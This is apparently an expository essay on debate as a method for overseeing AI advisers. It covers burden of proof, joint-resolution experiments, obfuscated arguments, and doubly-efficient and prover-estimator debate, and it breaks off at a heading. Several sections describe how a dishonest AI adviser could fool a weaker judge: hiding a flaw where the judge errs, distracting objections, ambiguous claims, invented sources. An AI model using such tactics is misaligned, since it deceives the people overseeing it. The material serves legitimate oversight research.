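Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, reaches a more favourable result. Hearing the two parties is strictly better than having the arbitrator investigate alone, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are. This is because the arbitrator can decide who has the burden of proof, meaning who loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

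The earlier example of a drug trial helps explain why this is valuable. Suppose the adviser recommending the drug has an 80% chance of knowing the trial's result, but its opponent has only a 20% chance. Each reveals the result if it helps its case. If the drug works, only the adviser recommending it would reveal the result, so both will be silent 20% of the time. If the drug doesn't work, only the opponent would reveal the result, so both will be silent 80% of the time. Silence from both therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.25 and lowers the probability that the drug works from 50% to 20%. The judge should put the burden of proof on the better-informed adviser and reject the drug if both are silent.

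In the 1996 version of the paper, Shin attributes the advantage to increasing returns, meaning that each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the last. A better-informed party can present evidence more often, and its silence also reveals more. *Essays on communication games with multiple informants* finds that the burden of proof also makes the advocate who bears it work harder to collect information than an impartial decision maker would. This extra effort more than makes up for the advocate's incentive to distort what they find.

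If both advisers are copies of one model with the same information, the judge can't assign the burden of proof to the one that knows more. But some claims should be easy to prove if they are true. An adviser that says a short computer program contains an error should be able to point to the error, and the judge can reasonably rule against an adviser that can't.

### How far the economics applies to AI

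These models describe people who dislike effort and must be paid to make it. AI advisers need no wages, and developers can see how much computing time each one uses, so the argument that advocates are cheaper to motivate matters less for AI.

Training reinforces whatever behaviour earns a reward, so a lone adviser rewarded for persuading the judge has no reason to look for evidence that would counter its own case. Developers could reward it for the judge's accuracy instead, but they would have to know the right answers, and debate is meant for questions where they don't. Rewarding opposing advisers separately avoids this problem because one of them always gains from finding evidence the other left out.

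It is less certain that a trained model will respond to its reward as an investigator responds to a contract. For instance, a model that refuses to defend a false answer is following habits from earlier training, even though refusing will lose it the debate. The assumption that nobody can forge evidence is also doubtful, because an AI adviser can invent a source.

### Resolving a disagreement together

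Zero-sum debate discourages advisers from changing their minds. In OpenAI's holiday example, an adviser that switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through should lose. Jiang and colleagues tested a procedure that lets advisers switch. Two models answer a question separately. If they disagree, they look for the crux, the premise or step that causes the disagreement. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and this continues until they agree or reach five turns. A weaker model then reads the exchange and gives its own answer.

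The researchers used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly at graduate level, from the tests GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| Procedure | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Standard debate | 49.2% |
| Both advisers argue separately, without interacting | 57.0% |
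| Joint resolution | 62.1% |
| Always taking the stronger adviser's first answer | 64.6% |

The researchers kept only questions on which exactly one adviser was right at the start, so tossing a coin between the two answers would score 50%. Debate did no better, so the judges' verdicts had a likelihood ratio of about 1. With joint resolution the ratio was about 1.6, if errors were evenly spread, but a judge who knew which adviser was stronger could have done slightly better by ignoring the discussion.

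The benefit also depended on the advisers. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, joint resolution raised the judges' accuracy from 46.3% to 67.6%. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it raised accuracy only from 52.2% to 56.5%, and judges who heard the two advisers separately did better, at 59.3%. On the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, judges advised by this second pair chose the right answer less than 40% of the time, well below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

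The judge contributed very little. Its accuracy is approximately

P(advisers agree on the right answer) + P(they still disagree) × P(judge then chooses correctly)

With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the advisers agreed in 607 of 619 cases, and the judge accepted their answer in all but two of those, so the second term was close to zero. The advisers' stated confidence would not have helped the judge notice a mistake, because it was nearly as high when they agreed on the wrong answer as when they agreed on the right one.

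Joint resolution may be less useful for judges who can follow the arguments. In another test, it helped the weakest judges by about 6 percentage points on average, but stronger judges did about 3 points better with debate. All these judges were AI models, and people may respond differently. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate improved people's accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy as a judge fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance.

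Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are generally honest, and write that a dishonest one would threaten debate and joint resolution to a similar degree. But in a debate, a dishonest adviser has to convince the judge while an opponent keeps objecting, whereas in joint resolution it only has to convince the other adviser. The objections then stop, and the judge almost always accepts the result. The other adviser is more capable than the judge and so should be harder to fool, but GPT-4o switched to the other model's answer in 86% of its moves, and more than 40% of those switches were from the right answer to the wrong one.

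## Whether refuting a lie is easier than telling one

A zero-sum reward gives each adviser a reason to expose the other's lies, but it doesn't ensure that they can. OpenAI's 2018 paper "AI Safety via Debate" rests on the central claim that, in a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, honesty should be the best strategy for both advisers. Otherwise, a good liar may win about as often as an honest adviser, and the judge's verdict will be little evidence of who is telling the truth (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

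"Harder to lie" means harder to win with a lie. A false statement is easy to make up, but in a debate it has to survive the replies of an opponent who gains by refuting it. OpenAI's researchers tried this informally with a game in which two players see a photo of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. One player has to lie, and each may reveal a single pixel to the judge. Suppose the honest player says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye, and the liar says it is a blade of grass in front of a dog. The honest player replies that grass would continue above or below the spot, and the liar has to invent another explanation. Eventually they disagree about the colour of one pixel, and the honest player reveals it. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie successfully, because every lie has to fit the surrounding facts.

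Photos are a favourable case because both players can see everything relevant and the judge can trust the pixel. OpenAI calls the central claim empirical because it may be true in some settings and false in others. We can work out mathematically what perfect advisers would achieve with a perfect judge, but we need experiments to learn how close real models and people come to that.

The first such experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The classifier recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. When the programs chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of debates, but only 74.4% if its opponent did not have to commit to a particular wrong digit beforehand. Neither program could misreport a pixel, so the experiment tested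 selective reporting, not outright lying.

### One path through a tree of arguments

OpenAI uses the board game Go to explain the reasoning behind debate. Suppose AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any person, recommends a move. A novice can't tell whether the move is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can show the best countermove, the first copy can answer it, and the two can keep playing until the game ends and the novice counts the score.

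Whether the first move was good depends on a huge number of possible continuations, and the novice has seen only one. That one is still good evidence, because both players chose their best move at every turn, so the loser would have played a better reply if it had one. Arguments have the same structure. If there are ten sensible things to say at each turn, a debate of six statements could go a million different ways, but the judge has to hear only one.

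This reasoning only works if the players are strong. When a beginner loses, they may have overlooked a winning reply, so the loss is weak evidence about the opening move.

OpenAI makes the idea precise using complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. The judge is a program instead of a person, and it has to finish in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Alone, this judge can answer only questions that it can solve quickly. With the help of one adviser, it can also confirm solutions that are hard to find but easy to check, such as a completed Sudoku. With two opposed advisers and enough turns, it can answer every question in a class called PSPACE, which contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation takes.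 One example is working out who wins from a given position in Go when the number of turns is limited.

The theorem assumes that both advisers have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake. OpenAI describes it only as an analogy and doesn't expect real systems to solve all these problems. The theorem does show that a judge much weaker than the advisers can still reach the right verdict.

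The judge may not have to read most of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one adviser writes out every step of a computation and the other points to a single step that doesn't follow. If the computation has about a million simple logical steps, the judge needs to read only 23 bits, of which 20 identify the step and three show whether it is right. This result also assumes that the advisers have unlimited computing power.

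### Catching a false count of primes

One of OpenAI's examples is a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to some limit. Suppose an adviser says there are 26 up to 100, when there are 25. The judge asks it to divide its count between the lower and upper halves of the range. The two counts must add up to 26, so at least one is false. The opponent chooses a half with a false count, the liar has to divide that count as well, and they continue until the range is a single number.

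| Range in dispute | Liar's count | True count | How the liar divides its count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 | 15 in 1–50 and 11 in 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 | 6 in 51–75 and 5 in 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 | 2 in 76–88 and 3 in 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 89–94 and 2 in 95–100 |
| 95–100 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 95–97 and 1 in 98–100 |
| 98–100 | 1 | 0 | 0 at 98 and 1 in 99–100 |
| 99–100 | 1 | 0 | 1 at 99 and 0 at 100 |

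The liar now has to maintain that 99 is prime. The judge sees that 99 is 9 × 11 and rules against the liar, after doing only seven additions and checking one number. The liar could have chosen a different number as the extra prime, but had to choose one. An adviser that correctly says 25 can't be caught this way, because its count is right in whichever half the opponent challenges.

The method works for much larger ranges. With a limit of one billion, the advisers would reach a single number after about 30 divisions. But the opponent needs the true counts to know which half contains the false one. In the table's example, an opponent that guessed would have to be right seven times in a row to catch the liar, which has a probability of less than 1%. The judge has so little to do because the opponent has already worked out the true counts.

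To get the same result with ordinary questions, five things have to be true:

- Every false case has a flaw that someone can state.
- The opponent can find the flaw for about what it cost the liar to make the case.
- The judge recognises the flaw when the opponent points it out.
- The liar can't rescue its case with a false rebuttal.
- The two advisers are about equally capable.

### Whether every false case has a flaw that someone can state

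In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski defines a "defeater" as an explanation of why a proposal or an argument is bad. He starts from a hypothesis by Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, that if an outcome would violate our values, someone could explain to us why. Demski extends the hypothesis to arguments, so that every bad argument has a defeater, including any defeater that is itself a bad argument. The reason to believe this is that it's hard to say what would make an argument bad if no explanation could show that it was. Demski considers Armstrong's hypothesis neither clearly true nor clearly false.

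A misleading case can be hard to refute because it may not contain any false step. OpenAI gives the example of simulating a process that involves chance. A liar could choose random events that are each plausible but extremely unlikely to occur together. For instance, the simulation could show a fair coin coming up heads 20 times in a row, which has a probability of about one in a million. An opponent could easily point this out for a coin, but OpenAI doubts that more complicated simulations always contain such an obvious sign.

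A flaw may also take longer to demonstrate than the debate allows. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analyse a simple model in which the advisers take turns revealing facts and cannot lie about them. The judge updates perfectly on each fact, and an adviser does better the closer its answer is to the judge's final belief. If the answer depends on no more facts than each adviser has turns, the honest adviser can reveal all of them and debate leads to the truth, but with one more relevant fact the result can be as wrong as possible.

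Suppose a machine works only if all 20 of its parts work, and the judge thinks each part has a 50% chance of working. In fact they all work. The honest adviser has ten turns and shows that ten parts work. The liar talks about something irrelevant. As far as the judge knows, the other ten parts have only about a 0.1% chance of all working, so the judge concludes that the machine is broken.

The honest adviser could win this debate if it were allowed to make a broader claim: "All 20 parts work, and my opponent can't name one that doesn't." The liar would have to name a part, and the judge would check it. Kovařík and Carey leave such claims out of their model but think they are critical to the success of debate. The debate about primes also depends on such claims, because the liar has to commit to a count for a whole range before anyone examines the numbers in it.

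Challenging a single claim is less effective when the answer depends on weighing many considerations. In a debate about whether to buy a car, suppose there are five independent arguments in favour, with likelihood ratios of 8, 4, 2, 2 and 2, and two against, each with a ratio of 8. Multiplying them gives 256 in favour and 64 against, so someone who was undecided should be 80% confident that buying the car is right. But if each adviser can make only two arguments, the judge hears 32 in favour and 64 against, and ends up just 33% confident. With five turns each, the judge gets the right answer. Kovařík and Carey show that debate is unusually simple when the evidence is independent, because both advisers should present their strongest arguments and it doesn't matter who speaks first. Even then, the debate has to be long enough for the judge to reach the right answer.

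Alternatively, one adviser could summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. OpenAI believes this works when the considerations combine simply, such as by addition, but is unsure whether it works in general.

### What it costs to find the flaw

According to a popular adage, refuting nonsense takes ten times as much effort as producing it. The adage seems to contradict the central claim, and it is often true of public arguments. Someone can make a dozen false claims in a minute, and a critic may need an hour to research each one.

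A critic in a debate doesn't have to answer every claim. OpenAI intends an adviser to win by exposing one flaw, even if it ignores the other arguments, whereas competitive debaters lose points for leaving arguments unanswered. Making many claims is therefore risky for a liar, because the opponent can pick whichever is easiest to disprove. If an AI system made 37 factual claims in a conversation, as in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, its opponent could choose any of the 37 to attack.

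The opponent doesn't have to explain the truth either. Consider the false idea that summer is warm because the Earth is closer to the Sun. The real explanation, the tilt of the Earth's axis, takes some time to understand. But to refute the false one, the opponent only has to mention that Australia has winter while Europe has summer. The judge has to wait for this reply, because a simple falsehood will beat a complicated truth if the judge decides too early.

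The rule that one flaw is enough can also hurt honest advisers. If an adviser makes 20 claims and each has a 2% chance of being wrong, there is a 33% chance that at least one is wrong. An adviser shouldn't lose a third of its debates over minor errors, so only flaws that undermine the conclusion should count. Judges then have to decide which flaws those are. OpenAI suggests that when an argument combines several pieces of weak evidence, advisers should state how confident they are in each, and opponents should be able to attack a weak point only if the adviser has overstated it. OpenAI also worries that judges will ignore the rule. If a liar makes one moving argument and one misleading one, a judge may still believe the moving argument after the opponent has exposed the other.

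A liar can also attack the honest adviser's case by raising an objection that seems decisive but has a good answer. Kovařík and Carey call this distracting evidence. For example, a liar might object that a drug is dangerous in combination with another medicine the patient takes, when the patient stopped taking that medicine last month. The honest adviser has to answer, because the objection would settle the matter if it were correct. If every objection takes one turn to raise and three to answer, refuting a lie is again harder than telling one, and the liar can keep its opponent busy until the judge runs out of patience.

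In the original theorem, the honest adviser may also need computation that grows exponentially with the length of the question, which no real system could perform. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, design debates in which an honest adviser needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem, and still wins against a liar with unlimited computing power. They present this as a formal version of the idea that telling the truth should be easier than lying. Human judges answer only a fixed number of questions, however long the computation is. If an adviser drafts a contract, for example, a person might need to read only a few sentences of it.

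These guarantees apply only if the adviser can write out its reasoning in a form that people could check in full, given enough time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) notes that they therefore cover fewer problems than the original theorem. On other problems, finding a flaw may take more computation than either adviser has, even if the two are equally powerful. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) lists this as a known way for the 2018 version of debate to fail.

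### Whether the judge recognises the flaw

The liar in the prime-counting example should have hidden its extra prime at 91, which looks prime but is 7 × 13. If the judge is right about 99% of numbers but mistakes 91 for a prime, a liar that knows this can win every time. The judge's average accuracy therefore matters less than their accuracy on the questions they find hardest, because the liar can choose where to put the flaw.

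Judges don't always need to understand what they are checking. OpenAI imagines a debate about a mathematical proof that is thousands of pages long and full of concepts the judge has never heard of. The advisers narrow their disagreement to a single inference. A judge who doesn't know what a monoid is can still see that if every monoid has an identity element and this object is a monoid, then this object has an identity element. OpenAI expects readers to be uneasy about this and asks whether people can reliably check statements containing words they don't understand. A further problem outside mathematics is that experts often use concepts that nobody can reduce to formal rules.

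People also tend to accept bad arguments for conclusions they already believe, which psychologists call belief bias. If the lie is something the judge already believes, a correct refutation may not change their mind. OpenAI suggests several remedies, including training judges and taking a majority vote. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 65% of the time. But voting doesn't help if the judges all share a false belief.

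Demski thinks it is a mistake to model human judges as slow but reliable, as the complexity theorem does. Demski imagines someone using an AI system to plan the shortest route through several cities. This person can add up the distances, but approves any route the system describes as "democratic" or "peaceful" without checking. An opponent could help by explaining the mistake. If judges are like this, the extra turns in a debate make up for their weaknesses but don't necessarily let them answer harder questions. Debate might then confirm only solutions that a careful person could have checked alone.

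### When every argument has a convincing answer

If an honest adviser exposes a lie, the liar can reply with another lie. The honest adviser can expose that one too, but the debate has to end. The honest adviser has a clear advantage only if the liar runs out of convincing replies before the debate is over.

Demski tried to design a scoring system that would encourage liars to give up. An adviser gains one point for a reply that seems to defeat its opponent's last statement, and loses two points if the opponent then defeats that reply. Suppose an adviser has noticed a lie, and the liar has a probability q of finding a convincing false rebuttal if the adviser exposes it. Ignoring anything that happens later, the adviser can expect to score

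1 − 2q

for exposing the lie, and nothing for conceding. It should therefore speak up only if q is below one half. Demski's rough conclusion is that lying has to be more than twice as hard as telling the truth.

In the discussion below *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that this could make matters worse. If false rebuttals are easy to find, the first adviser can lie and the second will concede to avoid losing points. Shah also argued that if every argument, honest or not, has a convincing answer, then no scoring system can make honesty the only stable strategy. Nothing in the game would distinguish honest statements from dishonest ones, and the winner might be whoever spoke last. Demski agreed, and acknowledged that there was little reason to prefer the new scoring system to a zero-sum one.

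Demski still suspects that a sufficiently intelligent adviser could find a convincing reply to anything, but hopes that false replies are much harder to find than honest ones. If this is right, debate could work well with moderately capable advisers and then get worse as they improve, because they would find more false replies.

Two checks can show when a debate has become a contest for the last word. OpenAI proposes asking judges for their opinion after each statement. If they are still changing their minds at the end, the debate has not settled anything. Kovařík and Carey suggest comparing debates in which the advisers speak in different orders. Suppose the judge ends up 30% confident in a claim when one adviser speaks last, and 70% confident when the other does. Whatever the right level of confidence is, at least one of these figures must be off by 20 percentage points or more.

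Kovařík and Carey also show that even a rational judge can keep changing sides. For example, a light might have many switches, each of which reverses it. The judge knows that most switches are off, and the advisers reveal the ones that are on, one at a time. After each one, the judge is confident that no others are on, but the next one reverses the verdict on whether the light is on. A judge who never changes their mind may still be wrong, because a prejudiced judge would also give the same verdict whichever order the arguments came in.

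### When one adviser is stronger

OpenAI acknowledges that in a debate, an adviser much stronger than its opponent may be able to tell lies that the opponent cannot refute. Go has a similar problem. A single game can show whether a move was good if the players are equally skilled, but otherwise it may show only which player is better.

A difference in skill between the advisers changes the likelihood ratio of a verdict. Suppose that having the right answer triples an adviser's odds of winning. Between two equally skilled advisers, the one with the right answer wins 75% of the time, so the verdict has a likelihood ratio of 3. Suppose instead that one adviser is more skilled, which quadruples its odds whichever answer it defends. It wins 92% of debates when it is right and 57% when it is wrong, so a win for it has a ratio of only 1.6. A win for the weaker adviser has a ratio of 5.6, but if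 a coin toss decides who defends which answer, the weaker adviser wins only about a quarter of debates.

Using two copies of the same model should make the advisers equally skilled, but speaking first or last may still be an advantage. OpenAI suggests having them write at the same time, holding two debates with the order reversed, or giving one side bonus points, as in Go, where the player who moves second gets extra points. None of this helps if one answer is harder to defend. In the debate about the machine with 20 parts, two identical advisers would have had very different chances of winning.

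### Whether advisers can learn to win honestly

According to the complexity theorem, an adviser with the right answer has a winning strategy, but training may not find it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) examine this gap in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. They also doubt the theorem's assumption that AI's main advantage over people will be computing power. They think the advantage is more likely to be that AI systems have learned facts about the world that people have not.

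In the model, one adviser proposes an answer to each new question and defends it, and the other attacks it. The advisers do not know in advance which arguments the judge will accept. They hear the judge's verdicts but never find out the correct answers.

The results depend on what the advisers are trying to achieve. In one example, the same question comes up repeatedly, and the first adviser can use either a sound argument or a weak one. The sound argument always leads the judge to the right answer. After the weak one, the verdict depends on what the second adviser says. If the second adviser tries to minimise the number of debates it would lose in the worst case, never objecting is as good as any other strategy, because in that case its opponent always has the right answer and the sound argument, and it loses every time whatever it does. But if it never objects, a first adviser that starts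 with the wrong answer and the weak argument will keep winning with them forever. On average, at least a quarter of the proposed answers are then wrong. If the second adviser instead tries to minimise the number of debates it loses unnecessarily, the expected number of wrong answers is at most 1.5, however many debates there are.

Lechner and colleagues also construct a problem on which opposed advisers with this better goal can still be wrong half the time, while advisers that cooperate make at most one mistake. They suggest that training advisers to cooperate might be a promising alternative to debate. But their cooperating advisers share the goal of finding the right answer, and people need debate because they can't be sure an AI system has that goal. Still, the example shows that a theorem about perfect play can be a poor guide to what advisers will learn.

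In ordinary machine learning, where the system sees the correct answers, a few wrong ones usually cause about the same number of extra mistakes. Lechner and colleagues prove that when advisers learn from debate, each wrong verdict by the judge can cause many more. They construct problems that advisers could learn with d mistakes if the judge were perfect, but on which k wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes proportional to k × d, even if the advisers cooperate. The harder the problem is to learn, the more mistakes each wrong verdict can cause, so a judge who is wrong in 1% of debates could train advisers that are wrong far more often.

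## Obfuscated arguments: false conclusions with a flaw nobody can find

An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion, with a flaw that neither adviser can feasibly locate. The honest adviser can know that the conclusion is false and still be unable to say which step is wrong. In the debate about how many primes there are up to 100, the honest adviser caught the liar because it knew the true count for every part of the range. Without those counts, it could only have insisted that there was a mistake somewhere.

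### Debates between people about physics

Barnes and Christiano reported the problem in *Debate update* (2020) after running debates between people. The advisers argued about physics problems in front of judges who could follow an argument but probably couldn't solve the problems alone. To find such judges, the researchers kept only applicants who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

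Dishonest advisers could exploit several weaknesses in the original rules, and the researchers changed the rules to remove them.

| What a dishonest adviser could do | Repair |
|---|---|
| Avoid precise answers and steer away from weak points | Structured rounds, in which advisers state separate claims, object to each other's, and then debate one disputed claim |
| Make true claims that together suggest something false | Let the opponent dispute whether the claims support the answer |
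| Make an ambiguous statement and choose its meaning later | Cross-examination of a saved copy of the adviser |
| Return to the same question endlessly | Charge points for choosing what to debate next |
| Claim to be 99.99% sure when 98% is right | Score the accuracy of probabilities instead of counting wins |

Suppose an adviser says that a customer can cancel a contract within 30 days, without saying whether the period begins at signing or at delivery. It could later use whichever date suits its argument. In cross-examination, the opponent can ask a copy of the adviser, saved when it made the statement, which date it meant. The copy has no record of which part of the argument has since come under attack, so it can't adjust its answer to fit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that with a language model, this only requires removing the later messages from its input. People can't be copied,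 so in the physics debates a teammate who had read only the earlier part answered instead.

These repairs did not stop obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest adviser could construct one for every physics question they were studying, including problems about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each argument split the answer into smaller claims, then split those again. At the early splits, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and there seemed to be no easier way to find it than to check every claim.

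### Why the judge sees almost the same debate

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes, to illustrate the problem. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors. If finding them would take far more computation than either adviser has, both advisers know that the factors exist but not what they are.

The honest adviser says that RSA-2048 has prime factors, citing the test result. It defends the test with a two-step proof: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test is reliable. The dishonest adviser says that RSA-2048 has no prime factors. It picks a number X and claims separately that there is no factor below X and that there is none above X.

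At least one of the liar's claims must be false, but the honest adviser can't say which without learning something about the factors. If it guesses a range, the liar can split that range in two and do the same again. The liar can also copy the honest adviser's complaint by saying that one of the two steps in the proof must be wrong but it doesn't know which.

| What the judge sees | Honest argument | Obfuscated argument |
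|---|---|---|
| The adviser making the argument | Says every step is very likely to be right | Says every step is very likely to be right |
| Its opponent | Says there is an error but can't locate it | Says there is an error but can't locate it |
| A step the judge checks | Always correct | Almost always correct |

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The honest adviser could explain that mistakes in a short proof are much easier to find than the factors of a huge number. The liar's failure to find a mistake would then be good evidence that the proof is correct, while the honest adviser's failure to find a factor wouldn't be evidence that there are none.

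The physics arguments had no such obvious difference, because the honest ones were long too. Two of them already contained about 30 claims each when the advisers had worked out less than half of the argument. On the most basic claims, the advisers' confidence levels were never further apart than 96% and nearly 100%. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident of a claim to side with the honest adviser, which is hard for someone who does not know much physics.

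The advisers could debate whether an argument looks obfuscated, but in the discussion below the post, the replies from Barnes and Christiano's side were pessimistic about this. An expert who has solved many physics problems may suspect an argument because its approach feels messy. The expert may be right but can't easily show a layperson why.

### What a clean spot check is worth

If nobody knows where the flaw is, the judge can only check steps at random. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and that it is either completely sound or has one fatal flaw. The judge checks 20 different steps and always recognises an error. They will find the flaw 2% of the time, so a flawed argument passes with a probability of 98%. A sound argument always passes. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is therefore

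1 / 0.98 ≈ 1.02

A judge who was undecided before the check should now be 50.5% confident in the argument. To reach a ratio of 20, they would have to check 950 steps.

If the conclusion is false only when at least 50 steps are wrong, errors are much easier to find.

| Wrong steps in a bad argument | Steps checked | Chance that the bad argument passes | Ratio if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 98% | 1.02 |
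| 1 | 950 | 5% | 20 |
| 50 | 20 | 35% | 2.8 |
| 50 | 57 | 5% | 20 |

Checking nearly every step works only if the judge makes almost no mistakes. If they wrongly object to 1% of correct steps, fewer than one sound argument in 10,000 will pass 950 checks.

If the opponent knows where the flaw is, the judge has to check only the step it points to. In an obfuscated argument, the opponent can't find the flaw either, so the judge can do little more than check a step at random.

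Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can justify trusting two kinds of argument, those short enough for someone to find a single flaw and those that fail only if many steps are wrong. Debate may still help with arguments that are too long for an unaided person to check. But if the advisers have enough computation to search the whole argument, they could instead write it out in full and have a model trained to imitate a human checker go through it.

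This restriction is serious because experts often have good reasons that they can't turn into a short chain of steps. A doctor who has seen thousands of patients may be justified in being 90% sure of a diagnosis, and some of that confidence comes from patterns the doctor has learned and never put into words. Spelling out the case so that a layperson could verify each step might take far longer than making the diagnosis. Barnes and Christiano suspect that AI systems will know many things in this way, and that many important decisions will depend on that knowledge.

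### Writing the whole argument down

In the doubly-efficient debates that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, one adviser writes out its entire argument in steps a person could check. The other adviser points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. Obfuscation fails because the honest adviser can check every step with about as much work as it took to write them.

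Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if a problem takes T steps of computation to solve, the honest adviser needs a number of steps roughly proportional to T log T. The number of human judgements is fixed, whereas in OpenAI's original version it can grow with the length of the problem.

The method can also handle questions on which people disagree. For example, an adviser reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn should leave out any study with a clear flaw. The adviser might exclude a study and predict that 75% of people would call it flawed. If the opponent objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and the adviser loses if the share who call it flawed is too far from 75%.

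When human answers are uncertain, the theorem guarantees only that, if the honest side plays well, the judge accepts a true claim at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40% of the time. Acceptance therefore has a guaranteed likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the debate were repeated independently 101 times at these rates, the majority verdict would be right about 98% of the time.

A fixed number of human judgements can still be large. In the version for uncertain answers, the judge needs about 192 × (150K)² × log 100 answers on the disputed step, where K measures how much small errors in people's answers can change the conclusion. If K is 1, that is roughly 20 million answers. Proofs like this often use much larger numbers than a practical system would need. But in the worst case K grows in proportion to the length of the argument, so the number of judgements grows with the square of that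 length.

The larger limitation is that the adviser must write out its full justification. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of an AI system that has written a large program. To defend the program in this kind of debate, the system would need to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. An adviser whose answer comes only from recognising a pattern may have no such explanation to give. The theory also assumes that the advisers can accurately predict how people would answer every question in the debate.

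### How many judgements debate needs

Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked in 2026 how little of a debate a judge can read and still reach the right verdict. They proved that for any question debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the question's length. They also found a minimum. If the answer depends on every one of a million bits, the judge must read about 20 bits, because fewer would not be enough to single out one particular bit among the million. Letting the judge choose at random what to read saves at most three bits.

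These results show that human time need not be the obstacle. However, they assume advisers with unlimited computing power, so the opponent can always find the faulty step and tell the judge where to look. If the opponent cannot feasibly find that step, the judge in the earlier million-step example cannot know which 23 bits to read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debate between advisers with limited computing power as an open problem.

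### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, changes what the second adviser has to do. It no longer has to find the flaw. It only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem, and in that version a debate goes as follows:

1. One adviser, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes.
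2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. It then breaks the claim into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the advisers repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
5. When the remaining claim is simple enough, the judge answers it directly.

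The prover starts with a small reward, which is larger on average when the estimator considers the prover's answer more likely. After each round, the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims imply a new probability for the claim they came from. The prover gains the difference between this and the estimator's earlier probability if the change is in the direction the prover predicted, and loses it otherwise. In the last round, the judge's answer replaces the new probability. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

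Suppose the prover defends a false claim by dividing it into ten subclaims. Only one is false, and neither adviser knows which. In the older kind of debate, the opponent had to choose one subclaim to attack, so it would choose a true one 90% of the time and lose.

An estimator can instead say that exactly one of the subclaims is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. This is consistent with its belief that the whole claim is false. The prover now has to pick a subclaim and predict how the estimator is wrong. If the prover says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average it gains

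0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The prover also gains nothing on average by saying that 90% is too high, since it could gain only if it knew something about where the flaw is. It has also lost most of its initial reward, because the estimator thought its answer was probably wrong, so it would have earned more by arguing honestly.

An honest prover can catch an estimator that lies. Suppose the estimator gives a true claim only a 30% chance, and the prover says this is too low. If the estimator then gives the subclaims probabilities that make the claim likely, the prover earns the difference. If the estimator keeps lying, at least one subclaim must have the wrong probability, and the prover continues with the subclaim whose probability is furthest off. Eventually, either the estimator has to become more honest or the judge answers the final question. Rewards grow each round so that the prover's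 gain at that point outweighs its earlier losses.

### What the guarantees cover

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves two things about the procedure. One is completeness, which concerns true answers. If a prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable enough, it can earn an average reward of at least some value R, whatever the estimator does.

Soundness limits the reward for false answers. For any strategy the prover uses, some estimator can hold the prover's average reward to about R times the share of questions it answers correctly. A prover that answers 80% of questions correctly can expect only about 0.8R, so it gains by being right more often. The estimator needs more computation than the prover, but the amount is feasible if each round has few subclaims. The proof's bound on the estimator's computation grows at least eightfold with each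 extra subclaim, because the estimator must consider every combination of answers.

The two advisers must also have similar knowledge. In the discussion below *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving said that if the prover is a much stronger or very different model, it could make arguments that the estimator can't defend against.

Soundness holds only on average, so a false answer can still do well in a particular debate, and one debate may be weak evidence. A reader's confidence has to come from the training, which should produce a prover that rarely gives false answers. To test whether training has worked, developers can check whether the prover's average reward reaches R. If it doesn't, the prover may be giving false answers, or it may have no stable arguments for true ones.

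### True arguments that fail

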